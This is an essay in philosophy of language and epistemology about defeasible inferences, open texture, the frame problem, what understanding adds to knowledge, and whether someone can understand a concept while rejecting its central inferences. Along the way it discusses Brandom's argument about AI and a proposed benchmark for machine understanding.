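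Hlobil and Brandom want logical words that let people state the defeasible inferences they already make, whereas other logicians have tried to design logics that are themselves non-monotonic. "If I strike the match, it will light" states such an inference without making it more reliable. Horty (2026), in *Ulf Hlobil and Robert Brandom, Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons*, notes that Brandom's inferentialism centres on empirical language, while related work often leads to views about mathematics. Defeasible inferences are far more common in empirical language than in mathematical proofs, so a theory of meaning for empirical language has to accommodate them. However, the definition of a range describes only what a competent person can do, not how she does it.

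### Getting an entitlement back

Schaefer argues that Brandom's older and better-known account can't handle the third row of the match example. On that account, a defeasible inference entitles a person to its conclusion only if she isn't committed to anything incompatible with that conclusion. Brandom took incompatibility to be permanent. For example, "the patch is blue all over" is incompatible with "the patch is red", and no further information can make them compatible.

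Suppose Anna knows that someone has struck the match and that the match is in the field. Together, these claims are incompatible with its lighting, so she loses her entitlement to say that it will light. Then she learns about the cage. She ought to get her entitlement back, but she still believes both claims, and on Brandom's account together they are permanently incompatible with the match's lighting. She could regain her entitlement only by ceasing to believe one of them, although both are true.

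Being unable to return to an abandoned belief when new evidence supports it would be a serious defect in anyone's reasoning. Schaefer imagines a woman who hears on Tuesday that it will rain on Wednesday, and so gives up her belief that Wednesday will be sunny. If she couldn't return to that belief on Wednesday, when she saw a bright sky, she would barely count as rational.

Schaefer argues that anyone who takes the cage to show that there was never an incompatibility is confusing a defeated inference with a rejected one. Suppose Ben knows about the cage and Anna doesn't. Ben expects the match to light, but he should still judge that Anna isn't entitled to expect it, given what she knows. To judge this, he has to keep treating the second row as a good inference, though one that is defeated for him. That seems right, and it is especially damaging to Brandom, whose account of conversation depends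 on people keeping track of what others are entitled to say.

Schaefer's repair makes two changes. First, nobody may be entitled to two incompatible claims at once. Brandom had allowed this as long as the person had endorsed neither claim. Second, an inference defeats another with an incompatible conclusion unless the second inference's premises include all of the first's. The inference from striking, field and cage therefore defeats the inference from striking and field, but is not defeated by it. If neither inference includes all of the other's premises, they defeat each other. For example, the last Saturday before Christmas is a reason to expect a busy mall and a blizzard is a reason to expect a quiet one, so someone who knows only these two things should expect neither.

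Schaefer's objection succeeds against the account it addresses, but not against Brandom's current view. In *Logic and the Structure of Reasons*, Brandom holds that incompatibilities are just as defeasible as other inferences, so the newer theory can include the third row among the good inferences. That captures the fact that Anna recovers her entitlement but doesn't explain why, and Schaefer's repair likewise needs the third row as a separate inference. Pollock's approach explains more. The cage undercuts the inference from the field to the match's not lighting, so the original inference is good again. A person who knows what a Faraday cage does can work this out even if she has never thought about matches in cages.

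### The vase in the foam

A defeater can remove a claim, or it can remove only something that would normally follow from the claim. A vase packed in foam will probably survive a fall, but it is still fragile. Philosophers say that the foam masks its fragility. Suppose that a pupil believes that a vase is fragile because of a label on its box, and then learns one of the following:

| New information | "The vase is fragile" | "It will break if I drop it" |
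|---|---|---|
| Thick foam surrounds the vase | Keep | Give up |
| The vase is steel, painted to look like china | Deny | Deny |
| The shop puts that label on every box | Suspend, for want of a reason | Suspend, for want of a reason |
| The box arrived on a Tuesday | Keep | Keep |

A pupil who hears that a fragile vase is packed in foam should stop claiming that it will break if dropped, but should still call it fragile. If the pupil then hears that someone has taken the vase out of the foam, they should claim again that it will break if dropped. A pupil who stops calling the vase fragile on hearing about the foam probably thinks that "fragile" just means "will break if I drop it". Asking the pupil to sort vases and saucepans on a shelf wouldn't reveal this mistake, and neither would asking what follows from an ordinary vase's being fragile.

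The same issue arises for Tweety the penguin. Penguins are exceptional birds because they don't fly, so a very cautious reasoner might stop assuming that they have other typical features of birds, such as wings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians call this the drowning problem, and they count it against a formal system if learning that Tweety can't fly also blocks the conclusion that Tweety has wings. Robert Koons suggests that a reasoner should give up only the features causally connected to the exception. He would not assume that penguins have strong forelimb muscles, because those are causally connected to flying. Penguins do have powerful wing muscles, because they swim with their wings, so his suggestion gives a sensible default that further knowledge can override. Deciding how much to give up requires knowing why a claim's consequences normally follow from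 it, and someone who had only memorized those consequences wouldn't know which to keep.

### Cases that no rule foresaw

In the examples so far, a well-informed person can say whether the claim still applies. Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that this isn't always possible. Suppose that something looks and behaves like a cat but grows to gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. It might be a cat with extraordinary properties or an animal of a new species, and past use of the word "cat" doesn't settle which. Zeifert, in *Rethinking Hart*, quotes Waismann as saying that people cannot completely foresee the conditions in which they will have to use a word. Waismann called this feature of empirical words their open texture.

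Waismann thought that no definition of an empirical word could provide for everything that might happen. This open texture is different from vagueness, which people can reduce, for example by agreeing on a height for "tall". The gigantic cat is also different from a defeater in Pollock's sense. Someone who learns that the cat is a toy with a motor in it has a defeater, and should stop calling it an animal. Watching the cat grow to the size of a house is relevant too, but it may leave someone unsure what to call it.

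Ben-Yami objects that Waismann doesn't properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge, and seems to think that only definitions can draw boundaries. The first objection has some force for the gigantic animal, because a biologist might examine it and find that it is a cat after all. In that case the word "cat" applied all along and people just didn't know it. The objection is weaker for a vase that shatters whenever it falls and reassembles a minute later. People could know everything about this vase and still disagree about whether to call it fragile. An examiner who used such a case shouldn't expect a single correct answer. A competent pupil would probably notice that the case is strange, and could explain which part of the usual role of "fragile" it fits and which it doesn't.

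### Can this ability come from simpler ones?

Brandom (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism*, uses defeaters to argue for pessimism about one approach to artificial intelligence. Some abilities can be built from simpler ones by following a procedure. A pupil can learn to multiply and subtract without being able to divide, and then needs only the right procedure to do long division. Brandom asks whether the ability to talk is like this, so that an algorithm could assemble it from abilities that something without language could have. He says he has no conclusive argument against this, but thinks updating one's beliefs is the best candidate for an ability that can't be assembled this way.

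The argument starts from the point that what a new belief changes depends on everything else a person believes. Anyone who can talk can also invent endlessly many properties. Jerry Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on, so switching on the fridge turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon. Similarly, when the oldest inhabitant of Provo, Utah, dies, a stranger can suddenly gain the property of having the same eye colour as the town's oldest inhabitant. A person would never finish if she had to check each of her beliefs against such facts, for example by asking whether a floor that now consists of fridgeons will still bear her weight.

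Designers of early AI systems faced a version of this difficulty, the frame problem, when they needed a program to work out what an event leaves unchanged. A permanent list of irrelevant properties wouldn't solve it. If running the fridge and the kettle together overloads a fuse, then whether the fridge is on matters to someone making tea. So a person must be able to tell which facts to ignore for each inference. Brandom adds that people can ignore only what they could have attended to, and that only creatures with language can attend to fridgeons. He concludes that only those creatures can have the ability to ignore fridgeons, and that there is no reason to expect an algorithm could build this ability from the abilities of creatures without language.

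Schaefer (2011), in *A Defence of AI-Functionalism Against Brandom's Arguments from Holism*, replies that animals face much the same problem and cope with it. A lioness will pounce on a young animal unless its large parents are nearby. While stalking a zebra, she pays no attention to the fact that the pebble beside her paw is smaller than the zebra, or to the possibility of spinning round three times. She would attend to spinning if a circus made her do it for food. A dog can learn that it may not lie on the bed, that nobody punishes it when its owner is out, and that the slam of a certain car door means the owner is back. Schaefer thinks there is no fixed limit on what could matter to animals either, since they can combine what they do and notice in indefinitely many ways.

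Schaefer also questions whether people need a special ability to ignore things. Most people never think about fridgeons until they hear of them in a philosophy class. Their surroundings, training and interests direct their attention elsewhere, without their having considered fridgeons and found a good reason to set them aside. He admits that this doesn't explain why people attend to the things they do.

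Schaefer seems right that one can ignore something by never thinking of it. His animal examples are less convincing for the opposite skill, noticing that a fact one normally ignores has become relevant. The lioness would need many sessions in the circus before spinning mattered to her. A person who hears once that the fridge and the kettle overload the fuse can use this immediately, and can also see that it stops mattering when an electrician installs a separate circuit. Language makes this possible, and neither the lioness nor the dog does anything quite like it.

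But even if only language users have this skill, simpler abilities might still combine to produce it. Long division consists of multiplying and subtracting, yet pupils who can only multiply and subtract can't find a quotient. Brandom anticipates a similar objection and answers that we have no idea how anyone could assemble the skill of sorting relevant from irrelevant properties. That may have been true in 2007, but people's not knowing how to do it then doesn't show that it is impossible.

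Brandom himself describes another way of acquiring the skill. He says children learn to talk through training, which can lead from one ability to another even if nobody can write down a recipe for the second. Language models also acquire their abilities through training, but a trained model is still a program, and each of its steps is simple arithmetic that a machine without language could do. If such a model could update its beliefs as people do, an algorithm would have built the ability from simpler ones after all, although no programmer could have written that algorithm in advance. Brandom could hardly reply that the model was only pretending to talk, because he accepts that anything people can't distinguish from a human speaker, however long and varied the conversation, really is talking. His argument therefore can't settle in advance whether a language model has the skill. An examiner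 could test for it by telling a model about the fuse, then that the fridge is on, then that the fridge is white, and checking whether it revises its conclusion about the tea at the right moment.

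## What does understanding why a claim is true add?

A pupil may know when to stop expecting a vase to break, and when to start expecting it again, without any idea why fired clay shatters. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, disagree about whether an explanation would just give the pupil one more piece of knowledge.

On a view that goes back at least to Aristotle, understanding why something happened is simply knowing what caused it. Duncan Pritchard offers a counterexample, which the philosopher Stephen Grimm retells in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*. A family comes home to find that their house has burned down. The young son asks the fire chief why, and the chief says that it was faulty wiring. The chief is reliable and the boy believes him, so the boy seems to know what caused the fire. But he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, and Pritchard concludes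 that he doesn't understand why the house burned down.

Jonathan Kvanvig argues that there can also be understanding without knowledge. If he and Pritchard are both right, neither state guarantees the other.

### Right by luck

Kvanvig imagines a reader who learns from a history book why the Comanches dominated the southern plains of North America. Everything in the book is true, but most other books on the subject are full of errors, and she could easily have picked one of those. Many philosophers would say she therefore doesn't know what she has read. Since Edmund Gettier's work in 1963, most have accepted that luck can prevent a justified true belief from being knowledge. For example, someone who mistakes a rock for a sheep doesn't know there is a sheep in the field, even if a real one is standing behind the rock. Kvanvig thinks the reader still understands the Comanches' success, because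 she sees how the facts fit together, and it doesn't matter how she learned them.

Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, replies that how someone came by their beliefs does matter. Suppose someone drugs Albert's coffee, and he hallucinates his dog bumping into a table and knocking off a vase. By coincidence, this is really happening in front of him. Albert has all the true beliefs that Kvanvig asks for, but he could as easily have hallucinated a cat. Grimm denies that Albert understands why the vase fell, and it is hard to disagree. The same goes for someone who reads a history book whose author made everything up and happened to be right.

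It is harder to judge a reader who learns from a reliable book among unreliable ones. Pritchard compares this to asking a real fire officer about a fire when everyone else nearby is only dressed as one and would have answered wrongly. He thinks the person who asks gains understanding but not knowledge. Grimm answers with an example of John Hawthorne's, in which six children each pick a book at random and only one of the books correctly names the capital of Austria. Hawthorne finds that people asked which child knows the capital pick the one who read "Vienna". So perhaps Kvanvig's reader has knowledge as well as understanding. Grimm would be less willing to credit her with either if she had just believed twenty books of lies on other subjects.

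| The reader's book | Kvanvig | Pritchard | Grimm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, but surrounded by unreliable ones | Understanding only | Understanding only | Both, or in some versions neither |
| Unreliable, but right by chance | Understanding only | Neither | Neither |

Grimm's argument about unreliable books is the stronger one. The other row depends on intuitions that aren't very steady. In another of Grimm's examples, Becky sees a blacksmith's hammer shatter a chestnut. Usually the chestnuts there explode from the heat of the anvil just as the hammer touches them, but this time the anvil is cold and the hammer shatters the chestnut. Grimm says that Becky doesn't understand why it shattered. Yet she is in much the same position as the person who happens to ask the one real fire officer, and Pritchard says that person does understand.

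An examiner mostly doesn't need to settle this dispute. Kvanvig stipulates that his reader can answer all the relevant questions correctly, so no question about the Comanches would distinguish her from someone who had chosen their books carefully. Questions about other subjects might distinguish the two, if Kvanvig's reader believes whatever she reads.

### Understanding and truth

Linda Zagzebski holds that understanding is transparent, meaning that anyone who understands something also understands that they do. In Grimm's counterexample, you find a warm refrigerator unplugged and think you understand why it stopped working. In fact, a short circuit broke it, and someone then unplugged it for fear of fire. You can feel that you understand something when you don't, and most philosophers accept that nobody can understand why something happened by believing a false explanation.

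Understanding a whole subject may require less accuracy than understanding why a single claim is true. Catherine Elgin, whose examples appear in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, describes a seven-year-old who thinks that humans descended from apes. Elgin says that, strictly, humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that wasn't an ape, so the child's central belief is false. The child still seems to understand evolution better than someone who denies that humans evolved. Copernicus likewise advanced people's understanding of the planets although he thought that their orbits were circular.

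One reply is that scientists can use a false theory without believing it, as they do with the ideal gas law, which no real gas obeys exactly. This reply works for the gas law but not for the child or Copernicus, who believed what they said. It seems better to accept that understanding comes in degrees. The child can correctly say that humans and chimpanzees are related, but will go wrong if asked whether today's chimpanzees are our ancestors.

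### Grasping

Philosophers often say that the boy with the burned house has accepted an explanation but hasn't grasped it. Grimm tries to explain the difference. In his example, the gauges in his car all stop working, and his mechanic tells him the cause is a bad ignition switch. Grimm has excellent reason to believe this but can't see how a bad switch would disable the gauges. Being told more may not help. A student can accept every line of a proof on a teacher's word, including remarks about which step is crucial, and still not see why the theorem is true.

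Grimm's proposal comes from James Woodward, who ties explanation to questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Grasping how one thing depends on another means being able to say how changing one would change the other. Someone who understands why the fire started can say whether it would have started if the electricity had been off, or if the faulty wires had been far from anything flammable. This explains why people value understanding so highly, since anyone who can answer such questions knows what to change to prevent the next fire.

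Understanding why a claim is true also helps people check claims made by others. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that human scientists need to keep their understanding even if AI systems become better at producing reliable knowledge. This understanding includes the ability to explain claims and their limitations, and to challenge claims and reject them when necessary. Somebody has to check the systems without relying wholly on them, and a person who merely accepts their results can't do that.

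Grimm still counts understanding as knowledge, because there is more than one way to know something. Someone who reads on a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293 knows that it is true, but someone who works it out can also see that it couldn't have been otherwise. Grimm thinks people can know causes in both ways too, and that the second way amounts to understanding. Pritchard objects that people can see by reason alone that a sum must be right, whereas they have to learn about causes from experience. This difference weakens the comparison with arithmetic more than it weakens the view that understanding is knowledge, since someone could learn from experience how a fire depends on the wiring.

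The disagreement is partly about how much to include in "knowledge". Sullivan (2018) agrees that understanding why consists partly in abilities, but argues that ordinary knowledge involves abilities of the same kind. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, argues that the two are distinct because we judge knowledge by how a person came to believe something and understanding by what the person has achieved. Both sides can agree that the boy is missing something, and it is more useful for an examiner to identify what he is missing than to settle whether it counts as knowledge.

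### Hills's six abilities

Alison Hills gives the most detailed answer, listing six abilities that a person needs to understand why a claim p is true. Here q is the reason p is true, and p′ and q′ are the claim and the reason in a similar but altered case. In the examples below, p is that the vase is fragile and q is that cracks spread easily through fired clay. In the altered case, p′ is that the copper pot isn't fragile and q′ is that copper blunts cracks.

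| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why p | Follow a potter's account of why the vase is fragile |
| Explain why p in one's own words | Explain it to a younger child |
| Infer p from q | Hear how cracks spread in the clay, and conclude that the vase is fragile |
| Infer p′ from q′ | Hear what copper does to cracks, and conclude that the pot isn't fragile |
| Give q when told p | Hear that the vase is fragile, and say why |
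| Give q′ when told p′ | Hear that the pot isn't fragile, and say why |

Hills allows that people can have these abilities to different degrees, and that some cases may require others as well.

The list shows why being told an explanation isn't enough. Suppose a potter tells a pupil that the vase is fragile because cracks spread easily through fired clay. A pupil who memorizes this sentence can give the reason when asked about the vase, and the conclusion when given the reason. The copper pot is harder, because the sentence doesn't mention it. Hills makes the same point about someone who accepts on good authority that eating meat is wrong because of how animals suffer on modern farms. This person may have nothing to say when asked about fish, or about farm animals kept in better conditions. The authority could answer those questions too, but there would be further cases, and Hills thinks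 no number of extra facts guarantees the judgement to deal with a new one.

People can still learn to understand something by talking to others. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes deferring to a speaker from cooperating with one, and argues that cooperation can produce moral understanding. That fits how teaching usually works. The fire chief could show the boy a wire that heats up and let him ask questions until he could answer some himself.

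### Are the abilities the understanding?

Hills's abilities might be what understanding consists in, or they might only be signs of something else in the person's mind. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, illustrate the choice with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a table of measurements, while the other uses the formula

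distance = ½ × g × time²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula ignores air resistance, so on one test it gets 76% of the answers right and the table gets 83%. Anyone who equates understanding with the score on this test has to say that the program with the table understands falling objects better. Anyone who treats the score as mere evidence can look inside the programs and prefer the one with the formula.

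But someone who thinks understanding is an ability can prefer the formula too. The program with the table has a much narrower ability, because it can't answer for a time that isn't in its table. On this view, a test score is still only evidence of understanding, because an ability covers many more cases than any test can include.

Both views face objections. Having the right internal representation isn't enough for understanding if the person doesn't use it correctly. Chen and colleagues suggest we would hesitate to say that a person understood Newton's law of gravitation if she kept misapplying it, even if scientists found the law encoded in her brain. Against the ability view, Christoph Kelp imagines a being that knows everything but never draws an inference or makes a prediction. Kelp thinks this being understands everything, and concludes that understanding can't require the ability to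 do such things. But the being may have the ability without using it, just as a chess player keeps the ability to play while asleep. If it couldn't answer any what-if question however hard it tried, it would be much less obvious that it understood anything.

### A proposed benchmark

Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, adopt the ability view and propose a way to measure scientific understanding. They point out that teachers assess students by setting exams and exercises, without inspecting the mechanisms in their heads, and they see no reason to treat machines differently. Their tests have three levels of question:

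- **What-questions** ask for information, such as the charge of the electron.
- **Why-questions** ask for an explanation, such as why hedgehogs and bears both hibernate.
- **What-if questions** ask how things would change. For a weight bouncing on a spring, an examiner might ask what a stiffer spring would do to the time each bounce takes, or what would happen if the spring broke.

Experts in each field would write the questions, keep the answers off the internet as far as possible, and give some questions more weight. The results would measure a degree of understanding, and how much is enough would depend on the purpose.

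Barman and colleagues also adapt a proposal by Mario Krenn and others that an AI system understands a theory if it can teach the theory to a person so well that a referee can't tell the pupil's explanations from the teacher's. They object that the two sets of explanations might be alike because both are wrong, and that a good teacher might have a bad pupil. They would instead test the teacher separately, and test the pupil before and after the lesson with different questions.

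They assume that anyone who can answer what-if questions can also answer why-questions. This is doubtful for the simpler what-if questions. A weight on a spring takes 2π√(m/k) to bounce once, where m is the weight's mass and k is the spring's stiffness, so a pocket calculator can work out that a spring four times as stiff halves the time, but it can't explain why. Asking what happens if the spring breaks is a better test, because the formula no longer applies, and someone who knew only the formula wouldn't know that.

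The paper is a proposal and reports no model scores. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) cites it when discussing a different subject, the understanding of technology. Chen and colleagues' distinction also applies to any scores from such a benchmark. Someone who thinks that understanding depends on a model's internal workings could accept every score and still consider it an open question whether the model understands.

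### Understanding a claim and understanding why it is true

Understanding why a claim is true differs from understanding the concepts in it, most clearly in that only the former requires the claim to be true. Anyone who understands the concepts in "The vase is made of rubber" knows that such a vase would probably bounce, even if the vase is actually clay. But if it is clay, nobody can understand why it is made of rubber.

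People often understand the concepts in a claim without understanding why the claim is true. Sailors knew what tides were, and planned their voyages around them, long before anyone could explain tides by the moon's gravity. A person can also have good reasons for believing a claim that don't explain why it is true. A label on the box is a reason to think a vase is fragile, but the label doesn't make the vase fragile. What counts as evidence for a claim is part of its inferential role, so someone could master much of that role without being able to explain why the claim is true.

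It seems impossible to understand why the vase is fragile without the concept of fragility, because a person has to be able to think that the vase is fragile. A potter who lacked the concept might understand very well why the vase broke yesterday, but that is a different claim. To understand why it is fragile, she wouldn't need a perfect grasp of the concept, just as Elgin's seven-year-old doesn't need a biologist's concept of an ape.

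Understanding an explanation also depends on understanding its concepts, which makes Pritchard's example less clear than it looks. If the boy doesn't know that electricity can heat a wire, he may not really understand "faulty wiring". Grimm doubts whether the boy understands the chief's sentence well enough to believe it. The Volkswagen example is clearer, because Grimm presumably knows what an ignition switch is and still can't see how it affects the gauges.

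Even there, as a reviewer pointed out to him, Grimm does understand that the gauges would have worked if the switch had been good. Someone who couldn't infer even this from "The gauges are dead because of the switch" would hardly understand the word "because". So understanding the concepts includes some ability to answer what-if questions, and understanding why requires more of it.

An examiner can therefore use what-if questions to test whether a pupil understands a concept or why a claim is true. To test the concept "fragile", the examiner can ask whether a fragile vase would survive a fall if it were packed in foam. Asking whether a vase would be fragile if it were made of a new material in which cracks soon stop spreading tests whether the pupil understands why clay vases are fragile.

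## Can someone understand a concept and reject its central inferences?

Timothy Williamson argues in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) that understanding a concept does not require accepting any particular inference, because a competent speaker could have theoretical reasons for rejecting it. His claim covers even cases where rejecting an inference can seem to show a lack of understanding, as when someone calls a vase fragile but denies that it could ever break.

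### Peter and Stephen

Williamson picks a sentence that seems impossible to dispute, "Every vixen is a vixen", and imagines two native speakers of English who dispute it.

Peter thinks that "Every F is a G" is true only if there is at least one F. He also believes a theory he found online that foxes don't exist and that the British secret service fakes the sightings. If there are no foxes, there are no vixens, so he concludes that "Every vixen is a vixen" is false.

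Stephen believes in foxes but worries about vagueness. Foxes evolved from animals that weren't foxes, so some of their female ancestors were borderline cases, and Stephen holds that it is neither true nor false that such an animal was a vixen. He uses a three-valued logic in which 1 stands for true, 0 for false and ½ for neither, with this rule:

value of "if p, then q" = the larger of 1 − p and q

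"Every vixen is a vixen" then has the lowest value that "if x is a vixen, then x is a vixen" takes for any x. The conditional has value 1 for a clear vixen and for something that clearly isn't one, such as a saucepan. For a borderline ancestor, its value is the larger of 1 − ½ and ½, which is ½. The whole sentence therefore has value ½, so Stephen doesn't call it true or false.

These opinions are odd, but Peter and Stephen speak ordinary English. They learned it in the usual way, and other people have no trouble talking to them. Peter's view of "every" was standard in traditional logic for centuries, and it would be strange to conclude that medieval logicians didn't understand the word. If someone argued Peter out of his theory, he would say that he had been wrong about foxes, not that he had finally learned what "every" means.

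W. V. Quine wrote in *Philosophy of Logic* (1970) that someone who tries to deny a law of logic only changes the subject. On that view, Peter means something else by "every". But Peter intends to use the ordinary word, and he argues with other people about when sentences containing it are true. If he had changed the subject, they would have nothing to argue about.

Williamson argues against a strict link between understanding and assent. *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* describes this as the view that nobody can grasp the concept of a vixen without assenting to the thought that vixens are female foxes. The cases of Peter and Stephen don't count against the looser claim that people who understand "vixen" usually assent. Trobok, in *Defending Analyticity*, objects that if Williamson is right, we can't properly explain how we know that vixens are female foxes. The objection raises a fair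 question about knowledge, but it doesn't show that Peter fails to understand "vixen".

### A logician against modus ponens

Williamson invented Peter and Stephen, but Vann McGee is a real logician who rejected one of the best-known rules of logic. Modus ponens allows one to infer B from "If A, then B" and A. McGee (1985), in *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, used the American presidential election of 1980. Polls showed the Republican Ronald Reagan far ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with a second Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People who had seen the polls had good reason to believe two things:

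- If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
- A Republican will win.

Yet they had no reason to believe the conclusion, "If Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will", because Carter was much more likely than Anderson to beat Reagan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Reagan's chance of winning was 90%, Carter's 9% and Anderson's 1%. The first premise is then certain and the second is 91% likely, but if Reagan loses, Anderson's chance of winning is only 10%.

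In another of McGee's examples, he sees a large creature in a distant fisherman's net. He believes that it is a fish, and that if it is a fish, then if it has lungs, it is a lungfish. But he doesn't believe that if it has lungs, it is a lungfish, because if it has lungs, it is more probably a porpoise.

These examples all contain one conditional inside another, and McGee sees no reason to doubt modus ponens for simpler ones. He also shows that it conflicts with another attractive rule, exportation, which leads from "If A and B, then C" to "If A, then if B, then C". Anyone who accepts both rules can argue as follows:

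1. If Reagan or Anderson wins, and Reagan doesn't, then Anderson wins. (Logic alone guarantees this.)
2. So if Reagan or Anderson wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson does. (Exportation)
3. Reagan or Anderson will win. (The polls support this.)
4. So if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. (Modus ponens)

One can keep both rules by reading "if" as the material conditional of elementary logic, which makes "If A, then B" true whenever A is false or B is true. On that reading, line 4 is true simply because Reagan wins. McGee thinks ordinary English "if" plainly doesn't work like this. Anyone who agrees with him has to restrict modus ponens or exportation. If understanding "if" required accepting both without exception, people could therefore lose their understanding of the word by thinking carefully about it.

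McGee may be wrong. *From McGee's puzzle to the Lottery Paradox* compares the election to a lottery, where someone can reasonably believe of each ticket that it will lose while knowing that one will win. On this view, the problem comes from treating a high probability as enough for belief. The examples still trouble people who work on conditionals, as Lo Guercio and Rubin (2024) point out. Even if McGee is wrong, it would be absurd to respond by teaching him what the words mean, and his critics instead answer him with arguments about logic and belief.

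### Arthritis in the thigh

Peter, Stephen and McGee have thought harder about their words than most people. In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) describes a patient who knows less than he should about arthritis. The patient has many true beliefs about it, for example that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles, but he also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

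Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body, experiences and habits of speech, in a community where people use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. His complaint is not a mistake there. Burge says the man here has no beliefs about arthritis, because no word he knows, including "arthritis", means arthritis. The man is internally the same in both stories, so the difference in his beliefs must come from the people around him.

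If Burge is right, the actual patient has the concept of arthritis although he partly misunderstands it. One reason to think so is that he defers to his doctor about what the word means, as McKinsey makes explicit in retelling the story. *Social Externalism and Conceptual Falsehood* also sets out a rival reading, on which the patient's beliefs were not about arthritis until the doctor corrected him. This is hard to believe, because it implies that he wasn't thinking about arthritis even when he said he had it in his wrists. Philosophers commonly rejected Burge's general view at first, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, few still denied it by the early 21st century.

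Deference can't explain why Peter and Stephen count as understanding "every", because they know what everyone else says and still disagree. Burge's "Intellectual Norms and Foundations of Mind" (1986) gives an example closer to their cases. A man knows that people call sofas furniture for sitting on, but he suspects that sofas are really works of art or religious objects and that most would collapse under a person's weight, and he is willing to test this. He has the concept of a sofa because he and his opponents are talking about the same objects and can find out who is right. Someone could similarly take Peter to see a fox. No observation would settle Stephen's dispute about vagueness, but he and his opponents are still disputing the same question, and he offers them arguments.

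Burge's patient also has many true beliefs about arthritis. Someone who had heard the word only once and would accept anything a doctor said about it might be able to ask questions about arthritis but would understand very little. So deference may help determine which concept a person is using without showing how well they understand it.

### All inferences or only some?

Another objection to tying concepts to inferences comes from holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on all its connections with other words. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), Quine denied that a sharp boundary separates truths that hold because of what words mean from truths about the world. He argued that people can keep any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs, and that no statement is immune to revision.

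In *Holism* (1992), Jerry Fodor and Ernie LePore presented inferentialists with a dilemma. If every inference a person makes with a word contributes to its meaning, then Anna, who infers that fragile things are usually expensive, and Ben, who doesn't, have different concepts of fragility. When she says that a vase is fragile and he says that it isn't, they aren't contradicting each other. Anna's own concept would also change whenever she learned something new about fragile things. If only some inferences contribute, the inferentialist has to say which, and Quine's argument suggests that there is no principled way to do so. According to LePore (1998), almost everyone in linguistics, philosophy and the cognitive sciences accepts that some inferences help to constitute meaning, but they disagree about which ones.

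Fodor and LePore reject the reply that Anna's and Ben's concepts only need to be similar, because they think similarity is no easier to explain than sameness. To count the inferences that two people share, we must be able to say when they share one. Anna and Ben share the inference from "It is fragile" to "It will break if I drop it" only if they mean the same by "break", and on a holistic view they probably don't. This is a strong objection to explaining shared concepts by similarity. But an examiner can compare how two people respond to the same sentences without a theory of what it is to share a concept.

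Fodor concluded that having a concept doesn't consist in making any inferences. On this view, Peter and Stephen can have the concepts they argue about, but someone could also have the concept of fragility and draw no conclusions from it. A separate account would then have to explain what that person fails to understand.

### Attempts to draw a line

Paul Boghossian tried to identify which inferences someone must accept to understand logical words. In *Blind Reasoning*, where he and Williamson debated the matter, Boghossian suggested that people can be blameless in using a basic rule of logic they can't defend with an argument. In *Epistemic Analyticity* (2003), he explained this by treating willingness to use modus ponens as part of having the concept "if".

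For most concepts, Boghossian thinks much less should be required. A physicist can understand "neutrino" and doubt that neutrinos exist. She only has to accept a conditional claim, roughly that if anything has the properties that neutrino theory describes, neutrinos do. He calls a concept defective if people can have it only by accepting its theory outright, when a conditional version was available. People with such a concept could not ask the reasonable question of whether anything falls under it.

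Boghossian designed this condition to explain which concepts entitle people to their inferences, but it also suggests a reply to Peter, who denies "Every vixen is a vixen" but would accept "If there are any vixens, every vixen is a vixen". Stephen wouldn't accept even the conditional, because he gives "There are vixens" the value 1 and "Every vixen is a vixen" the value ½. The conditional's value is the larger of 1 − 1 and ½, which is ½. Boghossian also says that the most basic logical words can't have conditional versions, because stating a condition requires "if", and these are the kind of words over which Stephen and McGee dissent.

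Boghossian answers Williamson in *Inferentialism and the Epistemology of Logic* (2012) and in later work. He holds that understanding depends on what a thinker finds compelling when she considers an inference without relying on her other beliefs. Peter and Stephen may still feel drawn to "Every vixen is a vixen" and resist it only because of their theories. That is plausible if they adopted those theories recently, but a theory can become second nature. Suppose that after twenty years Stephen no longer feels drawn to the sentence, and nobody has noticed any change in how he talks. It would be strange to say that he had stopped understanding "every" during that time. Boghossian could say that Stephen would feel drawn to it again if he forgot his theory, but nobody could easily check this.

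In *Postscript*, written some twenty years after his first work on the subject, Boghossian still thinks that Williamson's argument fails, but he has become more doubtful about his own account. He doubts that it works for many concepts beyond logical words and perhaps theoretical terms, and he excludes colour concepts. He also points out that someone could have the concept of red without having the concept of green, so understanding "red" can't include knowing that nothing is red and green all over. He no longer uses the account to explain justification, mainly because people can't generally tell by introspection which of their inclinations their concepts require. If he is right about that, the experts who write a test can't identify the required inferences just by asking what seems obvious to them.

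Other replies keep the link between concepts and inferences but change what it requires. Williamson pointed out that he and Boghossian both understand "Boche" without accepting its inference from being German to being cruel. McCullagh, in *How to Use a Concept You Reject*, answers that they use the concept only to report what bigots say and think, which requires less than using it to describe people. This seems right about abusive words, but it doesn't help with Peter and Stephen, who use "every" to describe the world. McCullagh also notes a reply open to Brandom, on whose account a speaker's commitments don't depend on what the speaker is disposed to accept. Peter could then be committed to "Every vixen is a vixen" while he denies it. But this gives an examiner little help in deciding what Peter must be able to do to count as understanding the sentence.

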